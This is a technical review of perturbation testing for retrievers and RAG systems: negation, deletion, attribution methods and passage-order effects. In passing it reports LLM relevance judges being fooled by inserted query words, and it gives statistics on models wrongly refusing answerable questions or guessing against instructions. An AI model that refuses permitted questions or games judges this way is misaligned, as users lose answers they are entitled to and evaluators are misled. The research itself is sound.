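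Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring how similar the edited document is to the original and applying a threshold, which gives what they call a pseudo-relevance score. This method fails on a negation example in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025), which compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Across nine embedding models, the paraphrase scored 0.82–0.95 and the negation 0.93–0.97. The negation scored higher in eight models and tied in the ninth, so no threshold could accept the paraphrase and reject the negation.

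Cao found the same problem after repeating the comparison on a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the models on average placed a sentence closer to its own negation than to its partner in 51.57% of cases. Even for pairs rated above 0.8, the partner was closer in only 77.25% of cases. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a much longer sentence, where two nearly identical versions had a similarity of 0.96 and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

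Antonyms carry the same risk, since changing one word can reverse the meaning without changing the topic. *Sentence Smith* (2025) generates antonym replacements, negations, and role swaps between two participants to test embedding models. Anyone who wants to use a threshold could first test it on edits like these. A threshold may still be good enough for judging topic, but it can't show whether a passage still supports an answer.

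Another solution is to create new judgments together with the edit. *NevIR* (2023) does this with pairs of documents that differ only in a negation. Crowdworkers wrote a query for each document, so the correct order is known for both queries. A ranker passes only if it orders the documents correctly for both, which random ordering does 25% of the time. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models, and all but one of the dense retrievers scored below 25%. Scores can fall below chance because a model that ignores the negation puts the same document first for both queries and never passes. The best ranker tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 77.3%.

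*Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) applies this approach to whole collections. It uses a language model to write documents that negate existing facts, and adds them to the collection with their own relevance judgments. The share of distinct facts covered by the top 20 results fell by 0.05 to 0.27, depending on the retriever and the dataset. Part of that drop may again be arithmetic, because the number of facts to cover grew while the number of results stayed at 20.

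A language model can also judge the edited text, and it is more sensitive to negation than an embedding, at least in short texts. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026), language models rated the similarity of a single sentence and its negation at only 18 to 52 out of 100 on average. The experiment always inserted the word "not", so the low scores may reflect the extra word rather than the change in meaning. The scores also depended on the position of the change and the length of the document. Surrounding the change with unrelated text raised the similarity scores.

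LLMs that judge relevance can be biased by some of the same changes that testers commonly make to documents. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that summarising a passage lowered its relevance label, while expanding a passage with a low label tended to raise it, even though both rewrites were meant to keep the meaning. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) reports that many models label a clearly irrelevant passage as relevant if it contains the query words. If a tester adds query words to an irrelevant document and the ranker wrongly promotes it, such a judge could also label it relevant, and the test would miss the fault.

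Kim and colleagues used a language model to check whether each edit had left the evidence intact and whether the two answers were equivalent. On 100 edited cases, two human annotators each agreed with the model 93–95% of the time and with each other 98–99% of the time. This is encouraging, but most of the agreement with the model comes from easy cases, since only 12 edits had changed the meaning and only 4 cases were faults. In 7 of the 8 disagreements, the model labeled two answers as equivalent that the annotators considered different, such as "late 2023" and "September 12, 2023".

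Human review is the best check available, but also the most expensive. A reasonable compromise is to have a language model judge every edit and have people check a sample. The sample should include extra cases where the edit was supposed to change the meaning or where the model reported a fault. In *RAG-TESTER* (2026), the automatic judge had a precision of 80.6%, so about one in five of the failures it reported was a false alarm.

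### Whether artificial edits resemble real noise

Some evidence supports Zhou and colleagues' concern that artificial edits may not resemble real noise. *RAG-TESTER* ran 72,000 tests and found substantially more failures with real PDF files than with documents generated for the test. *Robustness Risk of Conversational Retrieval* (2026) added text resembling ordinary conversation to the collection. Qwen3 embedding models ranked this noise highly, while other models were much less affected. Putting an instruction before the query largely fixed the problem. A tester who used other noise, or always included the instruction, could have missed this weakness.

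One option is to take the edits from real use. Search logs contain natural perturbations, because people often search again with an extra word. In a log of 39 million AOL queries, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found that 42% of users had issued logically related queries of this kind. Edits can also imitate retrieval errors, as they do in *RARE*. The sentence replacements by Zhou, Mulhem and Schwab imitate a retriever that finds the right subject but the wrong evidence.

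Unrealistic edits can also be useful because they are unusual. Software testers have long known that unexpected inputs often expose faults. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues point out that a string such as "5Y4W" looks meaningless to most people but could be part of a product number that someone needs to find. A tester who shuffles every word in a passage doesn't expect users to encounter such text, but wants to find out whether the ranker uses word order, which natural noise would rarely isolate.

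Artificial queries can show that a fault exists, but they don't reliably show how often users will encounter it. The 2012 study tested whether excluding a word from a search ever increased the number of results. With random dictionary words, this happened in 4.5% of tests on Google and 37.5% on Microsoft's Live Search, which made Google look far more reliable. With popular queries, the rates were about equal, at 15.5% for Google and 14.0% for Live Search.

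## Removing sentences and documents

Deletion is the simplest perturbation because the tester doesn't have to write new text and check that it is fluent and true. But it can make the remaining text unclear. If a tester deletes the first sentence of passage A, only "It premiered in Vienna on 30 September 1791" remains, and the passage no longer names the opera. The answer may then change even though the date is still there.

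Some tests, such as *TempPerturb-Eval*, delete text by a fixed rule. CREDENCE, RAG-Ex and RAGE try many deletions to find the text that a ranking or an answer depends on.

### Finding the sentences behind a ranking

In CREDENCE, Rorseth and colleagues search for the smallest set of sentences to remove in four steps:

1. Count the query words in each sentence. This count is the sentence's importance score.
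2. List the sets of sentences to remove, with the smallest sets first. Among sets of the same size, start with the highest total score.
3. Remove the first set and let the ranker score the shortened document again.
4. If the document is still in the top *k*, put the sentences back and try the next set. If it has fallen below rank *k*, record the set as an explanation. Stop after finding as many explanations as the user requested.

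In the "covid outbreak" example, where the fake news article fell from rank 3 to rank 11, *k* was 10 and the ranker was the neural model monoT5. The two removed sentences were the first and the last, and each scored two. Removing either one alone left the article in the top ten, but their combined score of four put them ahead of all other pairs. For an article of 12 sentences, a search like this takes 13 rerankings, while trying every sentence individually and every pair would take 78.

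Counting query words is only a guess about which sentences matter. A neural ranker may rely on a sentence about "the pandemic" that contains neither query word. The search would still find that sentence, but later, because the scores affect only the order in which it tries sets of sentences of the same size. A bad guess therefore makes the search slower but doesn't produce a wrong explanation, unless the user stops the search early.

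When users edit a document by hand in CREDENCE, the tool reranks it only against the rest of the original top *k* + 1, so with *k* = 10 the lowest rank it can reach is 11. If the automatic search works the same way, the article's new rank of 11 shows that it left the top ten but not how far it would fall in the whole collection. The explanation also depends on *k*, since removing one sentence might have been enough with *k* = 5.

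### Leave-one-out for a generated answer

A generated answer has no rank, so RAG-Ex needs a different way to measure change. Sudhi and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. **Decompose:** split the prompt into units, usually sentences.
2. **Perturb:** make one copy of the prompt for each unit, with that unit left out.
3. **Generate:** have the same model answer every copy.
4. **Compare:** measure how similar each new answer is to the answer in the reference run.
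5. **Weight:** normalise the similarities and reverse them, so that the unit whose removal changed the answer most gets the highest weight.

Removing a unit is one of the six edits available at step 2. For step 4, Sudhi and colleagues provide four measures for comparing two answers: similarity of sentence embeddings, the number of word edits needed to turn one answer into the other, a variant that scores answers higher if they begin the same way, and overlap of short word sequences.

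The measure used to compare answers can determine which sentence looks important. Suppose the reference answer is "*The Magic Flute* premiered in Vienna on 30 September 1791", and the model answers "1791" after losing passage A's second sentence. The number of word edits is large, even though the year is the same. If another deletion produced the full sentence with 1811 in place of 1791, only one word would differ, but the answer would be wrong. For short factual questions, it is safer to extract the fact and check whether it changed. Testers should also keep the raw answers, because normalised weights show which unit mattered most but not whether any unit mattered much.

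The evidence for RAG-Ex comes mainly from user ratings, apart from an F1 score of 76.9% against users' own markings. Users rated its explanations 3.42 for completeness and 3.45 for correctness, compared with 3.98 and 4.04 for a method that uses the model's internals. In their 2024 abstract, Sudhi and colleagues describe the two as almost on par, which seems generous. Models also answered more accurately when the explanations pointed to the question and the part of the context likely to contain the answer, a finding that is more useful to testers.

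In 2025, Sudhi and colleagues extended the method to dense retrievers. They remove one word at a time from a retrieved document, embed the document again, and measure how much its similarity to the question changes. This takes little compute because it doesn't require generating text. The explanations were 64.7% complete compared with the words that users marked. Sudhi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single words may not suit dense retrievers, since these models embed whole passages.

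### When one passage can replace another

Leave-one-out fails when two passages contain the same evidence. Suppose the model doesn't know when *The Magic Flute* premiered. Passages A and C both give the year, and the tester removes whole passages from the prompt:

| Passages removed | Answer |
|---|---|
| None (reference run) | 1791 |
| A | 1791 |
| C | 1791 |
| B, D or E (one at a time) | 1791 |
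| A and C together | Declines to answer |

Leave-one-out gives every passage a weight of zero, even though the answer depends entirely on passages A and C. Such redundancy is normal in search, because a good retriever returns several passages on the same point.

RAGE (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024, *RAGE Against the Machine*) deals with this by testing combinations of sources in two directions. The top-down search starts with all the sources and removes single sources, then pairs, then larger sets, until the answer changes. In the example, it stops at the pair A and C. The bottom-up search starts with the model's answer without any sources and adds sources until the model gives the answer that the user wants to explain. Here it would stop after adding A or C alone. The first search shows that the answer survives unless both passages are missing, and the second shows that either one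 is enough to produce it.

Among sets of sources of the same size, RAGE first tries those with the highest estimated relevance. The user can estimate a set's relevance by adding up either the retriever's scores for its sources or the model's attention to them across all layers and attention heads. Retriever scores are usually easy to get, but attention values are available only if the user can run the model locally.

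One example shows that a large set of documents can be a correct explanation. The question was how many times Novak Djokovic won a player of the year award between 2010 and 2019, and each document named the winner for one year. The model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, answered five, and RAGE cited the five documents for the years he won.

RAGE counts an answer as changed unless it exactly matches the original. If removing B changed "1791" to "It premiered in 1791", RAGE would report B as a counterfactual explanation even though the date is the same. For verbose models, comparing the facts in the answers is therefore safer.

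The main problem with testing combinations is the cost. With ten sources, the number of runs in addition to the reference run is:

| Sets removed | Runs | Redundancy it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| One source at a time | 10 | None |
| Up to two sources | 55 | Two sources with the same evidence |
| Up to three sources | 175 | Three sources with the same evidence |
| Every non-empty set | 1,023 | Any number |

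The last row includes the removal of all ten sources. If the tester does each run three times because the model's answers vary, one question takes 3,069 runs.

For factual questions, a quicker method is to remove all passages containing the answer string at once. If the answer changes, the tester can add the passages back one at a time to see which ones are enough to restore the original answer. This method can miss evidence that is worded differently. If the answer to a question about a premiere is 1791, for example, a passage that dates the premiere to the year of Mozart's death would remain.

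### Cheaper searches and what they miss

Another way to save runs is to remove random sets of sources and estimate each source's effect from the results. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) includes or excludes each source with equal probability and records how likely the model is to produce its original answer. It converts this probability *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which suits regression better because it has no upper or lower limit. It then fits a linear model that predicts this value from the sources present. Each source's weight in the linear model is its importance.

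In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, about a third of what leave-one-out would need. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sources, and the regression method, LASSO, pushes the weights of the other sources towards zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same reasoning to attribute answers to single tokens.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and summarisation with two small open models. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sources and measured how much less likely the original answer became. With 32 runs, ContextCite consistently matched or beat the other methods they tested, including leave-one-out. No method can beat leave-one-out at finding the single source whose removal lowers this probability most, because leave-one-out measures that directly, but it is weaker at choosing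 sources to remove together. ContextCite needs the probability of the original answer, which many commercial systems don't provide.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, also gives credit to redundant sources. Imagine adding the sources to an empty prompt in random order. The Shapley value of a source is the average improvement in the answer at the moment the source joins:

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,U(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-U(P_i^{\pi})\,\big]$$

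Here $U$ scores the model's answer given a set of sources, $\pi$ is a random order, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of sources that come before source $i$ in $\pi$. In this example, the answer scores 1 if it is 1791 and 0 otherwise. Passage A improves the score only if it comes before C, which happens in half of all orders, so A gets 1/2. C also gets 1/2, and the irrelevant passages get 0.

This solves the redundancy problem but creates another one. Suppose that instead of each giving the full answer, A and C each held half of the evidence, so that the model needed both. A would then improve the score only if it arrived after C, which again happens half the time:

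| Method | Either passage is enough | Both passages are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out weights of A and C | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values of A and C | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

A linear model fitted to random subsets, before any LASSO penalty, also gives 1/2 in all four cases. Neither method distinguishes redundant evidence from evidence that the model has to combine, but leave-one-out does. A tester who uses Shapley values or a regression should therefore add the few leave-one-out runs.

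Computing exact Shapley values requires running the system on every subset of the texts, so most tools estimate them. *TracLLM* (2025) describes adding texts in a sample of random orders and averaging the change each text causes. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that its approximation assumes the documents are independent, which is unrealistic for documents that answer the same query.

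*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) avoids the repeated runs. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The score for a point is that of the best available source, which makes the exact Shapley values easy to calculate. If A supports the date with a score of 1.0 and C with 0.8, they share the first 0.8 equally and A gets the remaining 0.2, so A receives 0.6 and C 0.4. On one dataset, the method came close to human relevance labels with 5.4% of the tokens that exact Shapley values required.

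Patel and colleagues designed MaxShapley to pay publishers fairly, and it may work well for that. It is not a perturbation test, because it measures whether a source supports the answer rather than whether the generator used it. A supporting source would receive the same credit even if the generator had ignored it and answered from memory.

If the tester wants certainty about combinations, rules are a better choice. Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, define a retention rule as a set of sources that always leads to a given result when all of them are present, whatever else is in the prompt. An omission rule is a set that always leads to a given result when all of them are absent. The rules separate the two cases that Shapley values confuse:

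- **If either passage is enough:** keeping A guarantees the answer, and so does keeping C. Only omitting both guarantees its loss.
- **If both are necessary:** only keeping both guarantees the answer. Omitting either one guarantees its loss.

To find retention rules, the algorithm starts with all the sources and works down to smaller sets. If the answer fails with some set of sources, the algorithm can skip every smaller set within it, because a rule has to hold whatever else is present and so none of those sets can be a rule. With ten sources, it needed about 500 runs to find retention rules and about 250 to find omission rules, instead of the 1,024 needed to test every set.

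These figures come from 50 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question should require two sources, with GPT-5 Mini as the generator. Retention rules required more runs partly because the model often answered correctly without the necessary sources, which left the algorithm fewer sets to skip. With a simulated model that never did so, the algorithm skipped about 75% of the sets instead of 50%. The number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of sources, and Rorseth and colleagues treat ten sources as the practical limit.

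Other researchers have made leave-one-out itself cheaper. *AttriBoT* (2024) uses smaller models as stand-ins and tests groups of text before single units, but finds that the smaller the stand-in, the less its results resemble those of the target model. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the leave-one-out values of all *n* tokens in a prompt within an error of ε, using a number of model evaluations proportional to

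$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

The formula does not contain *n*, so a longer prompt doesn't require more evaluations. They also prove that no algorithm of the kind they consider can do better by more than a constant factor. The guarantee requires the model's output to change smoothly as tokens fade out, and the method needs access to the model's internal calculations. They tested the method on a model with only 1 billion parameters. The result is impressive for long prompts, but the method estimates leave-one-out values, so A and C would still score close to zero.

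### Answers from memory and the no-document run

The examples so far assumed that the model could not give the date without the supplied text. If it can, it may still answer 1791 without A and C, and then no search over combinations will find evidence on which the answer depends.

Abbas and colleagues measured how well deletion shows whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the passages. They used AUROC, the probability that a method correctly ranks a random memory answer against a random passage answer, where guessing gives 0.5. Across six open models, leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67, and deleting all the passages scored between 0.62 and 0.75. ContextCite scored 0.51 on the only model they tested it on. They explain that deleting a passage removes support for an answer without giving the model a reason to prefer a different one. The model can then produce the same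 answer from another passage or from memory.

In a no-document run, the tester asks the question without any passages and checks whether the model gives the same answer. If it does, the model could have been answering from memory when it had the passages. A model told to answer only from the passages may decline even if it knows the answer, so the no-document prompt should ask for its best answer instead. The tester should run this prompt several times in case the model recalls the fact only sometimes.

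Together with the removal of all known evidence under the normal prompt, it gives four possible results:

| No documents | A and C removed | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Declines | Declines | The answer depended on A and C |
| Declines | 1791 | Another passage contains evidence or a useful hint |
| 1791 | Declines | The model knows the date but followed the instruction to use the passages |
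| 1791 | 1791 | Memory may have supplied the answer, and deletion can't settle it |

The second row is common in practice because datasets miss some of the evidence. One HotpotQA question asks whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed earlier. The dataset lists one necessary source for each band, but Rorseth and colleagues found that some supposedly irrelevant sources gave early release dates for Beastie Boys songs. Those dates and the source on The Shins, which formed in 1996, were enough to answer the question.

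They also found that GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 often guessed when evidence was missing, although the prompt told them to return "N/A". Many of the guesses were correct, perhaps because the models had trained on the Wikipedia articles behind the dataset. The experiment can't confirm this, because when there were no sources, the code returned "N/A" without calling the model. Running the models without documents would have shown which questions they could already answer.

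A model that can answer a question correctly without documents may still rely on the documents when it has them. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims that one model could produce without any passages. When they changed the fact in the passages, the model followed the passages in 191 of these cases. Its answers came from memory for 13.2% of the 220 claims, compared with 2.9% of another 205 claims that it could not produce unaided. The no-document run therefore identifies the questions for which deleting the fact from the passages is uninformative. For those questions, the tester has to change the fact instead.

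### Removing all the evidence

If removal leaves no evidence for an answer, a system meant to answer only from its passages should decline. Removal therefore tests whether the system detects missing evidence. The tester needs to count separately refusals, wrong answers, and correct answers given without evidence.

Park and Lee, in *Toward Robust RALMs*, reported an early test of this kind in 2024. They didn't delete anything. They selected questions for which none of the top five retrieved passages contained the answer string, which was the case for 32% of Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The prompt told the models to reply "unanswerable" if they could not find the answer:

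| Model | Declined | Wrong answer | Correct answer anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 2.8% | 95.79% | 1.4% |
| Gemma, 7B | 52.41% | 47.5% | 0.09% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.08% | 53.90% | 2.02% |

Gemma looks best in this table, but it also declined 28.59% of the questions whose passages contained the answer, compared with only 0.7% for Llama 2. Gemma's refusal rate rose by about 24 percentage points when the evidence was missing, and the rest of its apparent success came from often declining even when the evidence was present.

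Newer systems decline to answer much more often. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the gold passages from the collection for 400 questions in each of three datasets. An agent that combined keyword and embedding search declined 76.7% of the time and gave wrong answers 12.8% of the time. An agent that searched with explicit logical conditions declined 82.8% of the time and gave wrong answers 8.3% of the time. The paper suggests that the model can tell more easily that evidence is missing when a logical search fails, whereas embedding search always returns something related.

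The remaining answers, about 10% for the first agent and 9% for the second, were correct despite the removal. The paper calls this "gold leak". These answers could come from memory or from evidence left unlabeled in the dataset, and running the agents without documents would help separate the two.

Some models still decline too many questions they could answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, wrongly declined 25.9% of answerable questions on average, the highest rate among the models tested. Its rate was 14.8% in Japanese and 37.0% in English, so a result in one language may not hold in another. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) tested 16 models that had to choose between answering, refusing and reporting a conflict. Smaller models tended to answer every time, while larger ones recognised missing evidence but also refused questions they could have answered.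 With most prompting methods, accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

Studies disagree on whether larger models are better at declining questions when the evidence is missing. In Park and Lee's tests, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 declined 17.44% of the unanswerable questions, against 2.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models and found no benefit from size or from extended reasoning. The leading models of the time scored below 50% on tasks with several documents. But the benchmark also introduces subtler flaws than missing evidence and treats identifying the type of flaw as a separate skill, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model would answer after losing all its evidence.

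*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites a comparison by Setiawan in which telling small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A system that scores well after deletion may therefore still handle false passages badly.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* also covers questions for which only part of the evidence is missing. Suppose a user asks when *The Magic Flute* premiered and who wrote the libretto. If the tester removes C, A still gives the date, but none of the remaining passages name the librettist. The system should give the date and decline to name the librettist. A test that records only "answered" or "declined" can't distinguish that response from one that gives the date and invents a librettist, so the tester has to score each part separately.

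## Reordering passages and words

Reordering changes only the position of the evidence, so the answer should usually stay the same. Researchers nevertheless report effects ranging from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies use different tests.

### Three tests of order

| Test | Edit | Number of edits for five passages | What it can detect |
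|---|---|---|---|
| Position test | Move the gold passage through fixed positions and keep the others in sequence | 4 | Whether evidence works better in some places than in others, averaged over many questions |
| Swap | Exchange two passages | 10, of which 4 exchange neighbours | Whether an answer depends on where those two passages stand |
| Permutation | Shuffle the whole list | 119 | Whether any order changes the answer, though not which move caused it |

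A position test needs exactly one gold passage. In the running example, the tester should first replace C with an irrelevant passage, because C gives the same date as A.

Moving the gold passage always moves at least one other passage. Suppose five passages are ordered A to E, and A is the gold passage. If A moves to last place, the other four each move up one. If A and E trade places, B, C and D stay where they were, but E is now first. These changes in the other passages' positions matter when one of those passages is misleading.

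A position test can miss unstable answers because it reports averages. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) found this by reordering the answer options in multiple-choice questions. One Llama model's scores varied much less across positions in a reasoning version of the test than in the direct version (a spread of 0.81 against 5.56), but its flip rate was almost the same (53.25% against 54.74%).

### When a new order may change the answer

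Reordering the passages should not change the answer if each passage makes sense on its own and nothing in the prompt makes the order meaningful. If the prompt includes a statement that the most relevant passage comes first, a model that gives the first passage more weight is following the prompt. The tester should remove that statement or replace it with one saying that the order is random.

Order also carries information when the passages form a sequence. If a system splits passage A after its first sentence, the second piece makes sense only after the first. In a chain of undated emails, the last message may cancel an earlier one.

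Two technical problems can look like order effects. If the prompt is too long and the system cuts off the end, moving a passage to the end removes it. If the answer cites passages by number, the numbers should change with the order, so the tester has to match each number to its passage before comparing answers.

### The nearest order that changes the answer

RAGE, by Rorseth and colleagues, searches for a reordering of the retrieved sources that changes the model's answer, separately from its search for sets of sources to remove. It generates every order, sorts the orders by similarity to the original, and runs the model on the most similar ones first. The search stops when the answer changes or after a maximum number of runs.

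They measure similarity with Kendall's tau, which checks for every pair of passages whether both lists put the same one first:

$$\tau=\frac{n_c-n_d}{k(k-1)/2}$$

Here $k$ is the number of passages, $n_c$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both lists, and $n_d$ is the number of pairs in opposite order. Five passages form 10 pairs and have 120 possible orders. Swapping two neighbouring passages reverses one pair, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

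| Order | Pairs reversed | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| A B C D E (reference run) | 0 | 1 |
| B A C D E | 1 | 0.8 |
| B C A D E | 2 | 0.6 |
| E B C D A | 7 | −0.4 |
| E D C B A | 10 | −1 |

Four orders have a tau of 0.8 and nine have a tau of 0.6, so the search begins with the four, each of which swaps two adjacent passages. All four have the same tau, although replacing the passage in first place may affect the model more than a swap further down. Exchanging the first and last passages is a single swap, but it reverses the order of seven pairs, so the search reaches it late.

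In one demonstration, a user asks Llama 2 whether Novak Djokovic, Roger Federer or Rafael Nadal is the best tennis player. Each retrieved document ranks them by a different measure. The model answers Federer, who has the most match wins according to the first document. When that document is swapped with the second, the answer changes to Djokovic. Neither answer is a factual error, because the question has no single correct answer, but the user learns that the model's choice depended on the order of those two documents.

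In a second example, reordering the documents causes an error. The user asks who most recently won the US Open women's championship, and the last document names Coco Gauff as the 2023 champion. When that document is moved towards the middle, the model answers Iga Swiatek, who won in 2022. In the earlier example, which asked how many times Djokovic won player of the year, the model answered five in every order sampled.

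Ten passages have 3,628,800 possible orders, so RAGE can also test a random sample of them. It uses the Fisher–Yates shuffle, which swaps the last passage with one chosen at random from the whole list (possibly itself), then swaps the second-to-last with one chosen at random from the passages not yet fixed, and so on. This makes every order equally likely, and drawing $s$ orders of $k$ passages takes time proportional to $k \times s$.

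A small sample can easily miss a rare failure. If 6 of the 120 orders change the answer, 20 random shuffles have a 64% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 shuffles.

### Lost in the Middle and newer models

The best-known position test comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*. They took 2,655 real Google queries and gave each model 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, of which exactly one contained the answer. A retriever supplied the other passages, so these were on related subjects. An output counted as correct if a right answer appeared anywhere in it. With 20 passages, accuracy in percent was:

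| Model | Gold 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse when the evidence was in the tenth passage than when it was given no passages. This result made the paper famous, but even in 2023 the effect varied widely between models. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell 22 points between its best and worst positions, while Claude-1.3's fell about 4.

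Models might rely more on the first passages because search results are usually sorted by relevance. To test this, Liu and colleagues shuffled the irrelevant passages and stated in the prompt that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the gold passage was first and rose slightly when it was in the middle or at the end, but it was still lowest in the middle. Sorting by relevance therefore explains only a small part of the effect.

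The architecture may be part of the cause. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives mathematically that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, favours the start and end of its input before any training. *Found in the Middle* (2024) observed that documents at both ends received more attention regardless of their content. The pattern isn't universal, because *HELMET* (2024) found that, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally did best when the evidence was near the end, and often did better when it was in the middle than at the start.

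Newer models show much smaller differences. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 20-passage test with 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Results in other languages were less even. In Arabic, the gap was 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 but only 1.2 for GPT-5.2. Position had less effect on the two DeepSeek models when they were also run in thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before answering.

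A gap of 2.1 points is only about ten questions out of 500, and because the gap is the highest of five scores minus the lowest, chance alone would produce some gap. The test was also easier than the original, because Li and colleagues filled the prompts with random passages. That can't explain the whole improvement, since the 2023 models still had position effects when Liu and colleagues used random passages.

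Position can still matter a great deal when the edit moves the question. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a maths problem in the middle of other unanswered maths problems. Four models released in 2026 scored 16 to 56 points lower than when the problem came last. In the older models, most errors in the middle position matched the answer to a neighbouring problem. When a copy of the problem was added at the end, all nine models recovered to within 4 points at the shortest prompt length. RAG prompts usually end with the question, which avoids this failure, but a tester who changes the template could introduce it.

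### Position effects with real retrievers

If a model uses some positions better than others, a system could put its best passages there. RAGE can suggest such orders. It gives each source $i$ a relevance score $r_i$ and each position $j$ an expected amount of attention $a_j$, and looks for the order $\pi$ with the highest total:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i\,a_{\pi(i)}$$

where $\pi(i)$ is the position of source $i$. This is an assignment problem, in which every source has to get a different position. Sorting is enough to find the single best order, because the most relevant source simply goes to the position with the most attention. RAGE uses an assignment algorithm because it also returns the next-best orders, and it finds the top $s$ in time proportional to $s \times k^3$.

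The attention values are RAGE's weak point. It offers a preset V-shaped curve, high at both ends, but its demonstration uses the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and Liu and colleagues found that Llama 2 models of this size are biased mainly towards the end of the input. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which studies how bias in retrieved documents reaches the answer, also found that each position's influence differs between models and recommends estimating it for each model.

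Even measured positions may not help. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, first ran a controlled test with one relevant passage and four that were unlikely to mislead the model. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B ranged from 79.0% with the relevant passage in second place to 82.7% in fifth. They then used these measurements to arrange the top five passages from a real retriever and ranker:

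| Arrangement | Accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|
| Retrieved order | 68.5% |
| Reversed | 71.3% |
| Random | 71.0% |
| Most relevant passages in the best positions | 71.7% |
| Most distracting passages in the weakest positions | 70.8% |

No arrangement of passages was significantly better than random order for any of the four models tested. This is because good retrievers also give high ranks to passages that look relevant but lack the answer. More than 60% of queries had at least one strongly distracting passage in a dense retriever's top ten. Moving the top-ranked passages to the best positions therefore increases the influence of distractors as well as evidence. A position test with harmless filler leaves out these distractors, so it can overstate the effect of reordering in a working system.

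Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion on a larger scale. This team from Bloomberg and the University of Michigan tested 11 models on 1,500 questions, with 5 to 100 passages from two retrievers. They put the passages in the retrieved order, the reverse order and a random order, and computed three scores:

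$$\text{NDR}=\operatorname*{mean}_{q,k,o}\ \mathbb{1}\big[f(q,k,o)\ge f(q,0)\big]$$

$$\text{RSR}=\operatorname*{mean}_{q,\,i>1,\,o}\ \mathbb{1}\big[f(q,k_i,o)\ge f(q,k_j,o)\ \text{for all } j<i\big]$$

$$\text{ROR}=\operatorname*{mean}_{q,k}\ \big(1-2\,\sigma_o[f(q,k,o)]\big)$$

Here $f(q,k,o)$ is the correctness of the answer to question $q$ with $k$ passages in order $o$, $f(q,0)$ is its correctness without passages, and $\sigma_o$ is the standard deviation across the three orders. The no-degradation rate (NDR) measures how often RAG does at least as well as the model alone. Retrieval size robustness (RSR) measures how often a longer list of passages does at least as well as every shorter one. Retrieval order robustness (ROR) is higher when correctness varies less with passage order.

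Every model scored above 80% on all three, which Cao and colleagues call surprisingly good. But an average order score of 80% still means that about one question in five is right in some orders and wrong in others, and 90% means about one in nine. This is because, for a question marked right or wrong, a single disagreement among the three orders gives a standard deviation of 0.47, which lowers that question's score from 1 to 0.06. The score also ignores a change from one wrong answer to another, so a model that is always wrong gets 100%.

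Average accuracy hardly depended on order, though most models did slightly better with the best passages last, next to the question. GPT-4o and o3-mini did better with the original order. Choosing the best of the three answers to each question would have raised accuracy considerably, which Cao and colleagues take as evidence that each question has its own best order. Some of that gain is probably luck, because picking the best of several varying answers would raise accuracy even if order had no effect.

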